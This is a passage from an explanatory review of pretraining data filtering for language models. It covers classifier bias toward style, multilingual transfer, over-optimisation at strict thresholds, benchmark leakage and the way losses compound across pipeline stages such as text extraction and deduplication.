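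Some pages' scores changed much more than the average. A tea drinker's note about a cup with chocolate chips at the bottom scored 0.52. Rewritten in the third person under a heading, it scored 2.76, just short of the usual threshold. A description of a classroom exercise on binary code, which was already explanatory in style, went from 4.17 to 4.15.

The pair then took 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject domains and repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The rewritten versions scored higher on average in every domain. In books and literature, nearly three-quarters of them scored above the median of the originals. Subject also affected the scores. Science pages were among the highest scorers, and a threshold of 3 or 4 would give some domains far more than their share of the corpus.

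This is strong evidence that the classifiers respond to style, but it is less clear which aspect of style matters. One large model wrote all the new versions, and the study doesn't compare them with rewrites in another tidy style, so the classifiers may be responding to the prose of language models in general rather than to Wikipedia's conventions. The rewriting also wasn't perfectly faithful. The tea drinker mentioned steeping the tea three times, and the new version adds that this happened in a single day. Organisation counts towards the score under the FineWeb-Edu prompt, so a small rise may be legitimate, but a rise of more than two points for a note about tea is harder to defend.

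To find out whether the problem began with the teacher model, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 documents using the same prompt, with three raters for each document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers conclude that the teacher labels cause much of the problem.

That figure may not hold for the web as a whole, because they chose documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting. They also balanced the sample across the teacher's scores, so it contained far more high-scoring documents than a random sample would. If the teacher's scores contain random error, many of the high ones will be too high by chance. A second rater would then give those documents lower scores on average, even if the teacher had no bias.

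A gap of 0.77 points would also do no harm if it were the same for every page, because the developer could move the threshold by 0.77 points and keep the same pages. It would distort the corpus only if it were wider for some styles or subjects than for others, and readers can't tell from an average whether it is.

### Using English classifiers on other languages

The simplest way to filter text in other languages is to run an English-trained classifier on it. Ostendorff did this for about 28,000 websites, roughly half of them in English. DCLM's classifier, which scores from 0 to 1, gave non-English sites a median of 0.29 and English sites a median of 0.0005. A quality classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron project gave non-English sites the lower median, 0.37 compared with 0.49 for English ones. Non-English sites can't be both far better and clearly worse than English ones, so at least one classifier's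 scores must depend on the language itself. With a single threshold for all languages, DCLM's classifier would fill a corpus with non-English text, while Nvidia's would remove most of it.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful method. A large model translated about five million web pages from 100 languages into English, and FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier scored the translations. A small network then learned to predict those scores from a multilingual embedding of the original page.

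The team kept the top 10 percent of pages in each language and trained models on them. A one-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4 percent over nine benchmarks with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, 41.2 percent with a classifier built from multilingual examples, and 38.5 percent with no quality classifier. The differences were smaller for an eight-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the filtered text only at the end of its training.

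The classifier's ranking of pages partly carried over to languages missing from its training data. Even in Basque, which has no known relatives, it scored encyclopaedia-like text above ordinary web pages. However, a large model had written the encyclopaedia-like text for the test, so it differed from the web pages in both style and content, and either could explain the higher scores.

The absolute scores were lower in unfamiliar languages, so a single threshold would remove more pages from those languages. Keeping the top 10 percent in each language avoids this, but it assumes that every language has the same proportion of pages worth keeping.

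The team also tested whether an English notion of quality reduces a model's knowledge of other cultures. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 59.3 percent on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, when a version of the team's classifier trained only on English pages selected its data. It scored 61.6 percent with the version trained on all the languages and 61.4 percent with the classifier built from multilingual examples. This suggests that training the classifier on other languages helps, though the gap is small. The comparison doesn't include a model that finished its training on unfiltered text, so it can't show whether all three classifiers share a bias. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, filtered and unfiltered text gave similar results.

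In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and ran it on French. Its ranking of French pages had a correlation of 0.88 with that of a French-trained classifier, where 1 would mean the same order. Models trained on the French text it selected averaged 41.5 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the French-trained classifier and 39.5 percent for no selection. A different random seed could shift the French results by 0.8 points, so the Nordic classifier may not be better than the French one, but its 2-point gain over no selection is well above that.

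A classifier trained on Romance languages other than French agreed less with the French classifier, at 0.71. Turki and colleagues suggest that it had picked up patterns of Spanish or Italian grammar that don't fit French. But it was also trained on a larger and different set of positive examples, which could explain the lower agreement.

They also couldn't determine whether the classifiers detect meaning or just formatting. The positive examples in every language share features such as Wikipedia markup and question-and-answer templates, which look much the same in Danish and French. If the classifier relies on these features, its successful transfer between languages is another case of scoring style.

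### When a preference for style is useful

A classifier that responds to style can still be a good filter, because style is easy to detect in 512 tokens and careful writers may also be careful with facts. Suppose one page in ten is useful, and 60 percent of the useful pages have an encyclopaedic style but only 10 percent of the others do. By the odds formula for precision, that style multiplies the odds that a page is useful by six, from 1:9 to 6:9. Keeping only pages in that style therefore raises the share of useful pages from 10 to 40 percent. The filter loses two-fifths of the useful pages, but a developer with more text than it can train on might accept that if the remaining pages cover much the same knowledge.

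Wettig and colleagues found evidence that a preference for certain subjects and formats can help. They trained a model on text with the same mix of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's selection, but picked the pages within each group at random. The model averaged 53.8 percent over nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6 percent for one trained on the unfiltered corpus. The classifier's own selection reached 54.2 percent, so the mix alone gave 84 percent of the gain. For DCLM's classifier, the mix gave only 35 percent of the gain, which suggests that most of that classifier's benefit came from choosing between pages of the same type.

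The usefulness of the preference depends on the test. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, FineWeb-Edu's selection lowered the score from 57.5 to 56.0 percent. The team then set a quota for each topic and format, tuned to HellaSwag and the general-knowledge test MMLU, and used the classifier only to rank pages within each group. The HellaSwag score rose to 62.5 percent and the overall average to 56.2. The classifier's ranking within groups was useful, but its balance between groups could be improved, even as measured by these benchmarks.

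For the filter to work, style must also be linked to usefulness within each subject. Much of the best advice on repairing an old car may be in forum posts. If only 10 percent of repair pages are encyclopaedic in style, whether useful or useless, then style doesn't help distinguish the two, and a filter that selects for it discards 90 percent of the useful pages. Style also varies with where and how people learned to write, so the same preference can exclude writing in some dialects or by some social groups.

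Style is least useful for telling pages apart when all of them are fluent. To train a classifier for that case, Turki and colleagues took their negative examples from pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages were typically well written but uninformative. The French model's average score rose from 40.9 to 41.7 percent, about as much as a change of random seed could produce.

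Finally, style is easy to imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious authors could use it to get their text past the filters, and anyone with a language model can now easily produce encyclopaedic prose. In the example above, if 30 percent of the useless pages had that style instead of 10 percent, the style would only double the odds that a page is useful, and the share of useful pages among those the filter keeps would fall from 40 to 18 percent.

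## What happens when selection gets stricter

A developer whose filter admits too much junk can raise the threshold. This makes the corpus smaller but doesn't necessarily make it better, because the classifier's scores measure usefulness imperfectly. A high threshold selects pages that the classifier overrates as well as pages that are good.

### Selecting for error

A page's score is its true value plus an error:

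score = value + error.

Suppose a crawl of 1,000 pages contains three kinds of page. One kind is imitations, which have a textbook tone but no substance, such as advertisements laid out as lessons. The classifier scores each imitation 4 points too high.

| Kind of page | Number | Value | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good | 150 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Imitation | 50 | 1 | +4 | 5 |

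The next table gives the averages for the pages that survive at three levels of strictness.

| Pages kept | Average score | Average value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.65 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Top 20% | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Top 5% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Keeping the top 20 percent more than doubles the average value. Keeping the top 5 percent discards every good page and leaves a corpus worse than the unfiltered crawl. The developer can see only the average score, which keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Researchers call this over-optimisation of a proxy. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

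Errors don't always do this much damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score other models' answers, works out the case where value and error are independent and normally distributed. The expected value of an item with score s is then

mean value + (s − mean score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, a page that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. A higher threshold still always raises the average value. The average value can fall only if the errors follow some other pattern. They might be rare and very large, as with the imitations, or the score might depend on a feature that stops indicating quality at the extreme. Neither problem has much effect on a classifier's average accuracy, which depends mostly on ordinary pages.

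The formula also treats each page's value as fixed, but the thousandth explanation of photosynthesis adds less to a corpus than the first. A strict filter can therefore harm a corpus by keeping pages that are too similar, even if it ranks individual pages correctly.

### The first demonstration

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested whether stricter filtering keeps improving the trained model. The filter followed OpenAI's method for GPT-3, using a fastText classifier trained to distinguish raw Common Crawl from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The threshold varied at random from page to page, so some low-scoring pages survived.

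Gao made six training sets, discarding between 41 and 93 percent of documents. The stricter settings drew on more of the crawl so that each set contained 40 GB of text, which meant a shortage of text couldn't explain a worse result. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. As selection got stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell. Several tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern, with peaks at different levels of strictness. For GPT-3, OpenAI had discarded about 98.7 percent of its crawl, more than Gao did at any setting.

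To find out why, Gao checked what kinds of text were disappearing. The share of text resembling books held steady until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, began to decline earlier. If the filter selected good text in general, both shares should have risen as it removed junk. The decline in book-like text came before the main drop in scores for predicting the last word of passages from novels, and the decline in abstract-like text came before the main drop in scores for answering questions about biomedical research.

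This diagnostic is weak because Gao measured resemblance with classifiers trained to tell books or abstracts from OpenWebText, the kind of text the filter favoured. As the pages that passed the filter became more like OpenWebText, their scores for resembling other text would tend to fall. The test is therefore good evidence that the filter favoured one kind of text over another, but a poor measure of how much biomedical text it removed. The error bars on the task results account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs.

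Gao attributed the decline to the classifier's noise, as defined in the score formula above. But independent, normally distributed noise would have slowed the improvement, not reversed it. Gao also proposed that whole subjects were lost, which is the better explanation. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) similarly reports that DCLM's classifier probably gives too much weight to text useful for reading comprehension and too little to code. Adding code chosen for its diversity gave the best overall results.

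### Better test scores without better imitation

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier trained on good examples works by finding more text like them, as developers often assume. Their paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, is the retitled version of the one that documented the length shortcut. They trained classifiers on five sets of positive examples, kept the top-scoring k percent of a web corpus, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the result.

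Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the school science test, generally rose as k fell. The exception was a classifier trained on mathematical web pages, whose strictest selection did worse, perhaps because it was too specialised.

As selection got stricter, the trained models kept getting better at predicting the positive examples themselves only when those examples were ARC-Easy questions. With the other four sets, prediction improved at first and then got worse, which suggests that stricter selection did not keep bringing the corpus closer to the positives. For two of those sets, OpenOrca's chatbot answers and KnowledgePile's papers and blogs, the strictest selections produced models that predicted the positives less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

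This happens because the classifier's score rises with h(x)/p(x), the ratio of a text's frequency among the positives to its frequency on the web. Text that is typical of the positives can still rank low if it is also common on the web, as in this invented example.

| Kind of text | Share of positives | Share of crawl | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Explanations | 40% | 10% | 4 |
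| Plain prose | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Junk | 0% | 49% | 0 |

Keeping the top 51 percent of the crawl removes only junk, which brings the corpus closer to the positives. Keeping the top 11 percent also removes all the plain prose, which makes up half of the positives. Keeping the top 1 percent leaves only worked solutions.

Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As selection got stricter, models predicted the top group steadily better and the bottom group much worse. They also tested a method that resamples the crawl to match the classifier's positive examples directly. With OpenOrca as the target, this method produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did but scored worse on the benchmark.

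The team concludes from this that such filters work mainly by removing bad text. In another experiment that supports this view, they divided the crawl into bands by score and trained a model on each. Models trained on middle bands predicted text from the top 5 percent better than a model trained on that text did, possibly because the middle bands were more varied. This shouldn't happen if the classifier's top pages are the best training text in general.

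In another experiment, the team used a classifier to select the top 20 percent of the crawl and treated that selection as a new, very large set of positives. A model trained on this set reached 50.1 percent accuracy. The team then trained a second classifier on the new positives, and a model trained on the top 1 percent by its scores reached 53.8 percent. This may show only that strict selection beat lenient selection on the benchmark. The paper presents it as filtered text beating the high-quality set itself, but that set was a fifth of a web crawl.

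Accuracy also kept rising after most of the junk had presumably gone, which removing junk can't explain. The paper's other explanation is that the text the classifiers score highest resembles the tests. The higher a group of KnowledgePile texts scored, the closer it tended to be to ARC-Easy questions in an embedding space. Further training on the top-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile raised a model's ARC-Easy score, but training on the whole collection didn't.

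### Where the best cut-off lies

The best threshold seems to vary with the amount of computation, but the evidence conflicts. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and compared four thresholds. Keeping the top 3 percent worked best for training runs below 10²¹ operations, and keeping 10 percent worked best around 10²². They extrapolated that 30 percent would work best beyond 10²³, using trends fitted to runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ operations.

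Nait Saada and colleagues also found that the best cut-off differed between budgets, but they saw no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suspect that the extrapolation explains much of the disagreement, though the two teams also ranked pages differently. A default cut-off can be too strict even at a single scale. In the French experiments of Turki and colleagues, keeping 15 percent of pages gave higher accuracy on most benchmarks than keeping the usual 10 percent.

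### The circularity of benchmark gains

All these comparisons use benchmarks to decide which selection is best, and developers also use them to design the filters. Mizrahi and colleagues note that DCLM's developers chose their classifier's positive examples by comparing candidates' benchmark results. The MiniCPM team chose its examples in a similar way. When such a filter raises the same scores, the gain shows that the search for examples succeeded, but it is weaker evidence that the text is better for anything other than those benchmarks.

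Mizrahi and colleagues measured the difference using filters with explicit targets. One selected pages resembling training questions from 10 standard benchmarks, and another used 39 other benchmarks. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from each selection. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Selection | 10 standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
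| Similar to the 10 standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Selecting data to target the standard benchmarks raised scores on those tests by 1.7 points over DCLM's classifier but lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. A developer who looked only at the standard benchmarks would have chosen this filter, even though it did worst on the wider set of tests.

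Selecting training text only for its vocabulary can raise a model's benchmark scores. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) kept the fifth of DCLM's corpus whose word frequencies best matched those of seven benchmarks. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this text scored about 4.1 points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on a random selection, but about the same on four other tests. The gain was still 3.4 points when the team removed documents that shared 13-word sequences with the tests and repeated the experiment, so most of it did not depend on leaked questions.

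### Leaked test questions

Leaks are another worry, since many benchmark questions are on the web with their answers. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested whether quality classifiers rank such pages highly. They mixed 35 benchmark items into 99,965 web documents. Fifteen came from the general-knowledge test MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science). Each item was a separate document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution. Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents.

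DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5 percent. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked benchmark items high. The team's own classifier, trained on broader judgements of accuracy, clarity and usefulness, didn't noticeably favour them. The team suggests the classifiers' training examples explain the difference. DCLM's positives include instructions with answers and popular explanations from Reddit, which look much like solved exam questions.

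If a filter keeps only the top 5 percent of documents and all the leaked items are among them, their share of the corpus rises by a factor of 20 (1/0.05). A leak affecting one document in a million would affect one in 50,000 after filtering. A developer with a fixed training budget then needs text from a much larger part of the crawl to fill that budget, and so trains on more of the leaked items, even though the filter creates no new copies.

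Such a filter could enrich leaks at most twentyfold, and the experiment doesn't show that real filters reach this limit. The 35 items were clean and complete, whereas a real leak may be part of a long page with advertisements and comments. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) allows a check on real text with a different classifier. The study removed documents that had 13-word overlaps with English benchmarks. These made up 0.19 percent of the corpus filtered to the top 10 percent and 0.16 percent of the unfiltered one, an increase of about a fifth when the maximum was tenfold. For French, both rates were 0.14 percent. Many such overlaps may be chance matches or shared quotations, which would hide some of the enrichment in real leaks.

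Godey and colleagues also found the exact text of 24 percent of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers used DCLM's classifier. The figure for its predecessor was 1 percent, but the two datasets differ in other ways, and some matches are generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. One of the team's own models had the same gap, and every other model they tested also did better on the matched questions. These questions may have leaked widely or may just be easier.

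This makes the published gains from filtering harder to interpret on some tests, but it doesn't show that leaks produced them. In experiments by Mizrahi and colleagues, DCLM's classifier raised the average on the ten standard benchmarks from 63.3 to 64.8 percent. More than half of that gain came from MMLU, which rose from 54.6 to 63.1 percent, while HellaSwag and two tests of factual recall fell slightly.

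### Why developers filter anyway

*DataComp-LM* (2024) tested the leakage explanation by searching its filtered corpus for pages containing a question from MMLU or HellaSwag with at least one of its answer options, deleting the matching text and retraining a 7-billion-parameter model. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent and the HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4, so the deleted copies hadn't been raising the results. In the multilingual study, the filtered English corpus also beat the unfiltered one after overlaps with the benchmarks were removed. Text matching can miss reworded questions, so leaks could still explain some of the gain from filtering.

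There is also evidence that filtering improves scores on benchmarks the filter didn't target. Selecting pages similar to the 39 other benchmarks raised the average on the ten standard ones from 63.3 to 65.0 percent, although the two sets had no benchmark in common. In smaller runs, the benefit appeared only when the filter targeted more than about five benchmarks, and it grew with the number targeted. Targeting many benchmarks seems to select text that also helps on other benchmarks.

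When computation is scarce, filtering makes training much more efficient. Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that reaching a given average score on the ten benchmarks takes 4.7 times as much computation with unfiltered text as with their best selection, and 1.8 times as much with DCLM's selection. These figures imply that DCLM's classifier reduced the computation needed by about 60 percent compared with unfiltered text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all, but they accept that the choice of text matters a great deal when computation is limited.

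## How losses combine across the stages of a pipeline

A quality classifier scores only the pages that earlier stages have kept. By then, the developer has removed most of the crawl by extracting the text from each page's code, applying a series of simple rules and usually deleting duplicates.

### One pipeline from start to finish

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for how much each stage removed. The pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents, which the program Resiliparse extracted from 104 Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024. Seven groups of filters then ran in sequence.

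| Stage | What it removes | Documents removed | Share of whole pool | Share of documents reaching the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL rules | Addresses with banned words | 2.3 billion | 0.9% | 1% |
| Length rules | Very short or very long documents | 103.4 billion | 40.4% | 41% |
| Symbol rules | Too few letters and digits | 56.5 billion | 22.1% | 38% |
| Repetition rules | Much internal repetition | 32.1 billion | 12.5% | 34% |
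| Line rules | Little left after boilerplate lines go | 7.1 billion | 2.8% | 12% |
| English classifier | English score below 0.65 | 6.2 billion | 2.4% | 11% |
| Sentence rules | Under five sentences, or many odd ones | 9.3 billion | 3.7% | 19% |

These filters left 38.7 billion documents, and the last column is calculated backwards from that figure. The removals total 216.9 billion, 3 billion more than the drop from 252.6 billion to 38.7 billion. The published percentages fit a starting pool of about 256 billion, which would explain the difference. The English filter, a fastText classifier, is the only trained model in the table and accounted for just 3 percent of the removals.

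Deduplication then cut the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents by deleting exact copies, and to 9.8 billion by deleting near-copies. A third round removed long passages that recurred across documents, which cut the remaining text by 14 percent but left 9.7 billion documents.

The team used learned quality scores to remove documents only after these steps. One fastText classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics, and another scored their quality. The team dropped the lowest-scoring 40 percent of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) offers some support for repetition. In its experiments, with suitable training settings, up to ten passes over DCLM's strictly filtered corpus worked better than one pass over the tenfold larger corpus that contains it.

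The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in 80 of those extracted. The rules kept 15 percent of the extracted documents, deduplication kept 25 percent of those, and the final selection kept 33 percent of the remainder.

An error at one stage can also change what a later stage does. The topic classifier matched a large model's labels on 76 percent of test documents, but it recognised only 57 percent of those on history and geography. If it labels a history page as politics, the page's quality score, even if correct, is compared with the scores of political pages. The page must outscore the bottom 40 percent of them to be kept, and it then gets the weight meant for politics in the mix.

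### What text extraction leaves out

The Olmo 3 figures start after extraction, so they exclude any text that Resiliparse failed to recover. A web page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and an extractor has to separate the main text from menus, advertisements and hidden elements.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three extractors that developers of large open corpora have used. Resiliparse applies simple, fast rules. Trafilatura uses more elaborate rules designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well as prose. jusText divides a page into blocks and classifies each by features such as its length, its links and its stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

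The team ran all three on the same crawl and put each version through DCLM's filters, deduplication and quality classifier. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61 percent survived in only one. Part of this difference arises because separate rounds of deduplication can keep different copies of the same text. But deduplicating the combined versions again removed only 7 to 8 percent of the tokens, so most of the difference is not due to duplicates.

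Combining the surviving pages gives a developer more text. The table compares models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 276 billion tokens. CORE is a collection of language-understanding tests, and the first column shows the percentage of documents that the quality classifier admitted.

| Source of text | Tokens available | CORE score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse, top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
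| Resiliparse, top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three, top 11% | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three, top 11% for Resiliparse and 15% for the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 71 percent comes from the last row, which also uses a looser threshold for two extractors. With equal thresholds, the gain is 46 percent. The second round of deduplication reduces the 71 percent gain to 58 percent.

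Li and colleagues describe performance as unchanged, which is fair for CORE, but MMLU fell by about 2 points. Loosening the threshold on Resiliparse alone to get a similar amount of text lowered MMLU by 5.5 points. This suggests that many of the pages the other extractors recovered were better than those just below the classifier's threshold. The team couldn't afford to repeat the large runs, so small differences between rows may be noise.

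Losses at the extraction stage are systematic too. On 27 percent of sites with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor supplied at least 60 percent of those pages. jusText generally deleted tables, which no later filter can restore, and Trafilatura sometimes lost the contents of their cells. When a fifth of the training text came from pages with data tables, models trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9 percent on questions about Wikipedia tables, compared with 3.7 percent for Trafilatura and 1.6 percent for jusText.

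However, an extractor that yields fewer tokens isn't always worse. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own pipeline, compared two extractors on a set of crawl files. Resiliparse extracted 279 billion tokens and Trafilatura extracted 137 billion, but a small model trained on Trafilatura's output had the higher average benchmark score, 43.3 compared with 40.9. Much of the text that Trafilatura left out was therefore probably boilerplate.

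### When a page must pass every stage

The share of a group that survives a whole pipeline is

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where rᵢ is the share of the group's documents reaching stage i that pass it. Suppose each of five stages keeps 90 percent of news articles and 80 percent of forum posts. The pipeline keeps 59 percent of the articles (0.9⁵) and 33 percent of the posts (0.8⁵). If the two groups started out equal in size, forum posts fall from half of the combined total to 36 percent. A developer who checked the stages separately would find a gap of only 10 points at each.

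The formula is exact because each rate counts only the documents that reached the stage. Developers often measure a filter by running it alone on the whole crawl, and those standalone rates multiply only if the filters' decisions are independent. For two filters whose decisions have correlation ρ,

share passing both = r₁r₂ + ρ√(r₁(1 − r₁)r₂(1 − r₂)).

If two filters each keep 80 percent of pages, together they keep 64 percent when they are independent, 72 percent when their correlation is 0.5, and 80 percent when they reject the same pages. Five such filters could keep anywhere from 80 percent of the pages, if all reject the same fifth, to none, if each rejects a different fifth.

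Mohri and colleagues ran three of DCLM's filters separately on a sample of Common Crawl and counted the tokens each one kept. Their figures show how much real filters overlap.

| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| English classifier alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word filter alone | 50.4% |
| All the heuristic filters, including these three | 13% |
| The same, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

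If the first three filters were independent, they would together leave 6.4 percent of the data. The full set of filters, which includes others, left twice that, so many of the removals must overlap.

One reason is that different stages rely on the same words. The stop-word filter requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight that includes "the" and "with", and these words are also strong evidence of English for a language classifier. If the developer uses jusText, an even earlier stage relies on similar evidence. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that its stop-word test already removes pages without recognisable language cues.

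The quality score can act as another language filter. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a pipeline for organising web text that runs two language filters first. Its quality model then marks down text in the wrong language, which the paper counts as a third check. This helps keep the corpus in one language, but an English parts catalogue could do badly on several of these checks because it has few ordinary sentences.

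Overlap between filters reduces the total loss but makes its causes harder to find. If five filters reject the same fifth of the pages, switching off any one restores no pages. A developer who tested them this way would conclude that each was harmless, although together they remove 20 percent of the crawl. If each filter instead rejected a fifth of the pages independently, switching one off would raise the share kept from 33 to 41 percent.

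### When removal needs two flags

A developer who wants fewer wrongful removals can remove a page only when two filters both flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, their false-flag rates multiply, and so do their recalls. The table gives the results for two filters that each have a false-flag rate of 5 percent and a recall of 90 percent, on a crawl where one page in 1,000 should be removed.

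| | One filter | Two independent filters | Two filters with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate | 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% | 85.5% |
| Precision | 1.8% | 24.5% | 3.2% |

The correlation in the last column applies separately to the pages that deserve removal and to those that don't. It raises recall a little but removes most of the gain in precision, because the second filter repeats many of the first one's mistakes. In the two-stage biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B helped produce both the blocklist and the classifier's training labels. If that model wrongly associates some harmless subject with biological weapons, both stages may flag pages about it.

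Gowtham and colleagues applied the same idea to quality. Their pipeline drops a page only if two fastText classifiers both reject it. One is DCLM's classifier, and the other favours pages similar to benchmark questions. Because a bad page gets in if either classifier wrongly admits it, the team raised the threshold on DCLM's classifier to compensate. From one crawl, their pipeline kept 50 billion tokens, while DCLM's kept 40 billion.

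Models trained on the new corpus also scored higher, but the two pipelines differ in other ways. The second classifier also learned from the training questions of the nine benchmarks used for evaluation, so the higher scores partly result from targeting those tests.

### Why the blame depends on the order

The English classifier in the Olmo 3 pipeline removed 2.4 percent of the documents, while the one in the experiment by Mohri and colleagues removed 71.8 percent of the tokens. Most of this gap probably comes from when the classifier ran. Ettinger and colleagues saved computing time by running the Olmo 3 classifier late in the pipeline, when only about a fifth of the documents remained.

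Neither paper gives the share of documents that weren't in English. If half of Olmo 3's starting pool was in other languages, that would be about 128 billion documents. The English classifier removed only 6.2 billion, so the earlier rules would have removed about 95 percent of the non-English documents, minus any that the classifier let through. Rules designed for English prose could plausibly do this, but the published figures don't divide the removals by language.

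The two papers also use different units and crawls. Tokenizers trained mostly on English tend to split other languages into more pieces, so non-English text makes up a larger share of tokens than of documents.

The figures from Mohri and colleagues show how much the order of the stages alone can matter. Suppose the English classifier rejects everything the stop-word filter rejects, which is the greatest possible overlap.

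| Order | Removed by the English classifier | Removed by the stop-word filter | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English classifier first | 71.8% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Stop-word filter first | 22.2% | 49.6% | 28.2% |

Both orders produce the same corpus, but the first makes the stop-word filter look useless and the second makes it look responsible for most of the loss. A developer can assign the loss more fairly by running every filter on a sample of the raw crawl and recording every rule that each page fails. The developer can then average the share of pages each filter removes over all possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value. In this example, it would attribute 47 percentage points of the loss to the English classifier and 24.8 to the stop-word filter.

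The order of the rules doesn't affect the final corpus if they only accept or reject pages, but it can if some rules edit pages. For example, a page with a repeated menu may exceed the repetition limit but pass if the menu is deleted before the check. A pipeline can also edit a page instead of rejecting it.

Gowtham and colleagues tested this with small models. Language and address filters alone left 42.4 billion tokens after deduplication, and the resulting model scored 41.8. Adding a standard set of document filters cut the text to 23.4 billion tokens and raised the score to 44.2. Adding line cleaning and another document filter cut it to 21.0 billion tokens and raised the score to 44.7.

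The team then dropped a filter that rejected whole documents for containing bad words, and instead deleted the offending lines. This version kept 27.2 billion tokens and scored 45.5. The team added six other line rules at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer documents.

### Deduplication changes with its place and scale

The order matters more for deduplication because its decisions depend on which other pages are present. Suppose a text has m near-copies on the web, and a filter passes each with probability k. If the developer deduplicates first, the text survives with probability k. If the filter runs first, the text survives as long as any copy passes, which for independent decisions has probability

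1 − (1 − k)ᵐ.

With five copies and k = 0.3, the text's chance of survival rises from 30 to 83 percent. By the same arithmetic, if a safety filter misses 2 percent of dangerous pages, a dangerous text with 50 near-copies has a 64 percent chance of getting through when filtering comes first. These figures are upper limits if the filter's decisions on near-copies agree more often than chance, as they usually will. Near-copies close to the threshold can still receive different decisions because of a different header or extra comments.

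Developers usually deduplicate last because it takes a lot of computation. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual pipeline, moved deduplication ahead of filtering so that it couldn't later alter the measured effect of each filter. The team also recorded how many copies of each document it found, which preserves useful information because documents with more copies tend to be somewhat better, as Ettinger and colleagues note.

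Deduplication also removes a larger share of a larger crawl. In Olmo 3, deleting exact copies within each Common Crawl release removed 24 percent of the documents, and deleting copies across releases removed another 43 percent of the original number. A trial on a small sample would miss most of these duplicates. This may help explain why DCLM's full pipeline kept 2.1 percent of the tokens in the small sample that Mohri and colleagues used, but only about 1 percent, by their estimate, at full scale.

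### When filtered models label the next crawl

Models trained on filtered text also help build new filters. Olmo 3's topic classifier learned from labels generated by a Llama model, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Many of the positive examples for Olmo 3's quality classifier came from conversations with chatbots, and the negative examples came from a web corpus that heuristic rules had already cleaned.

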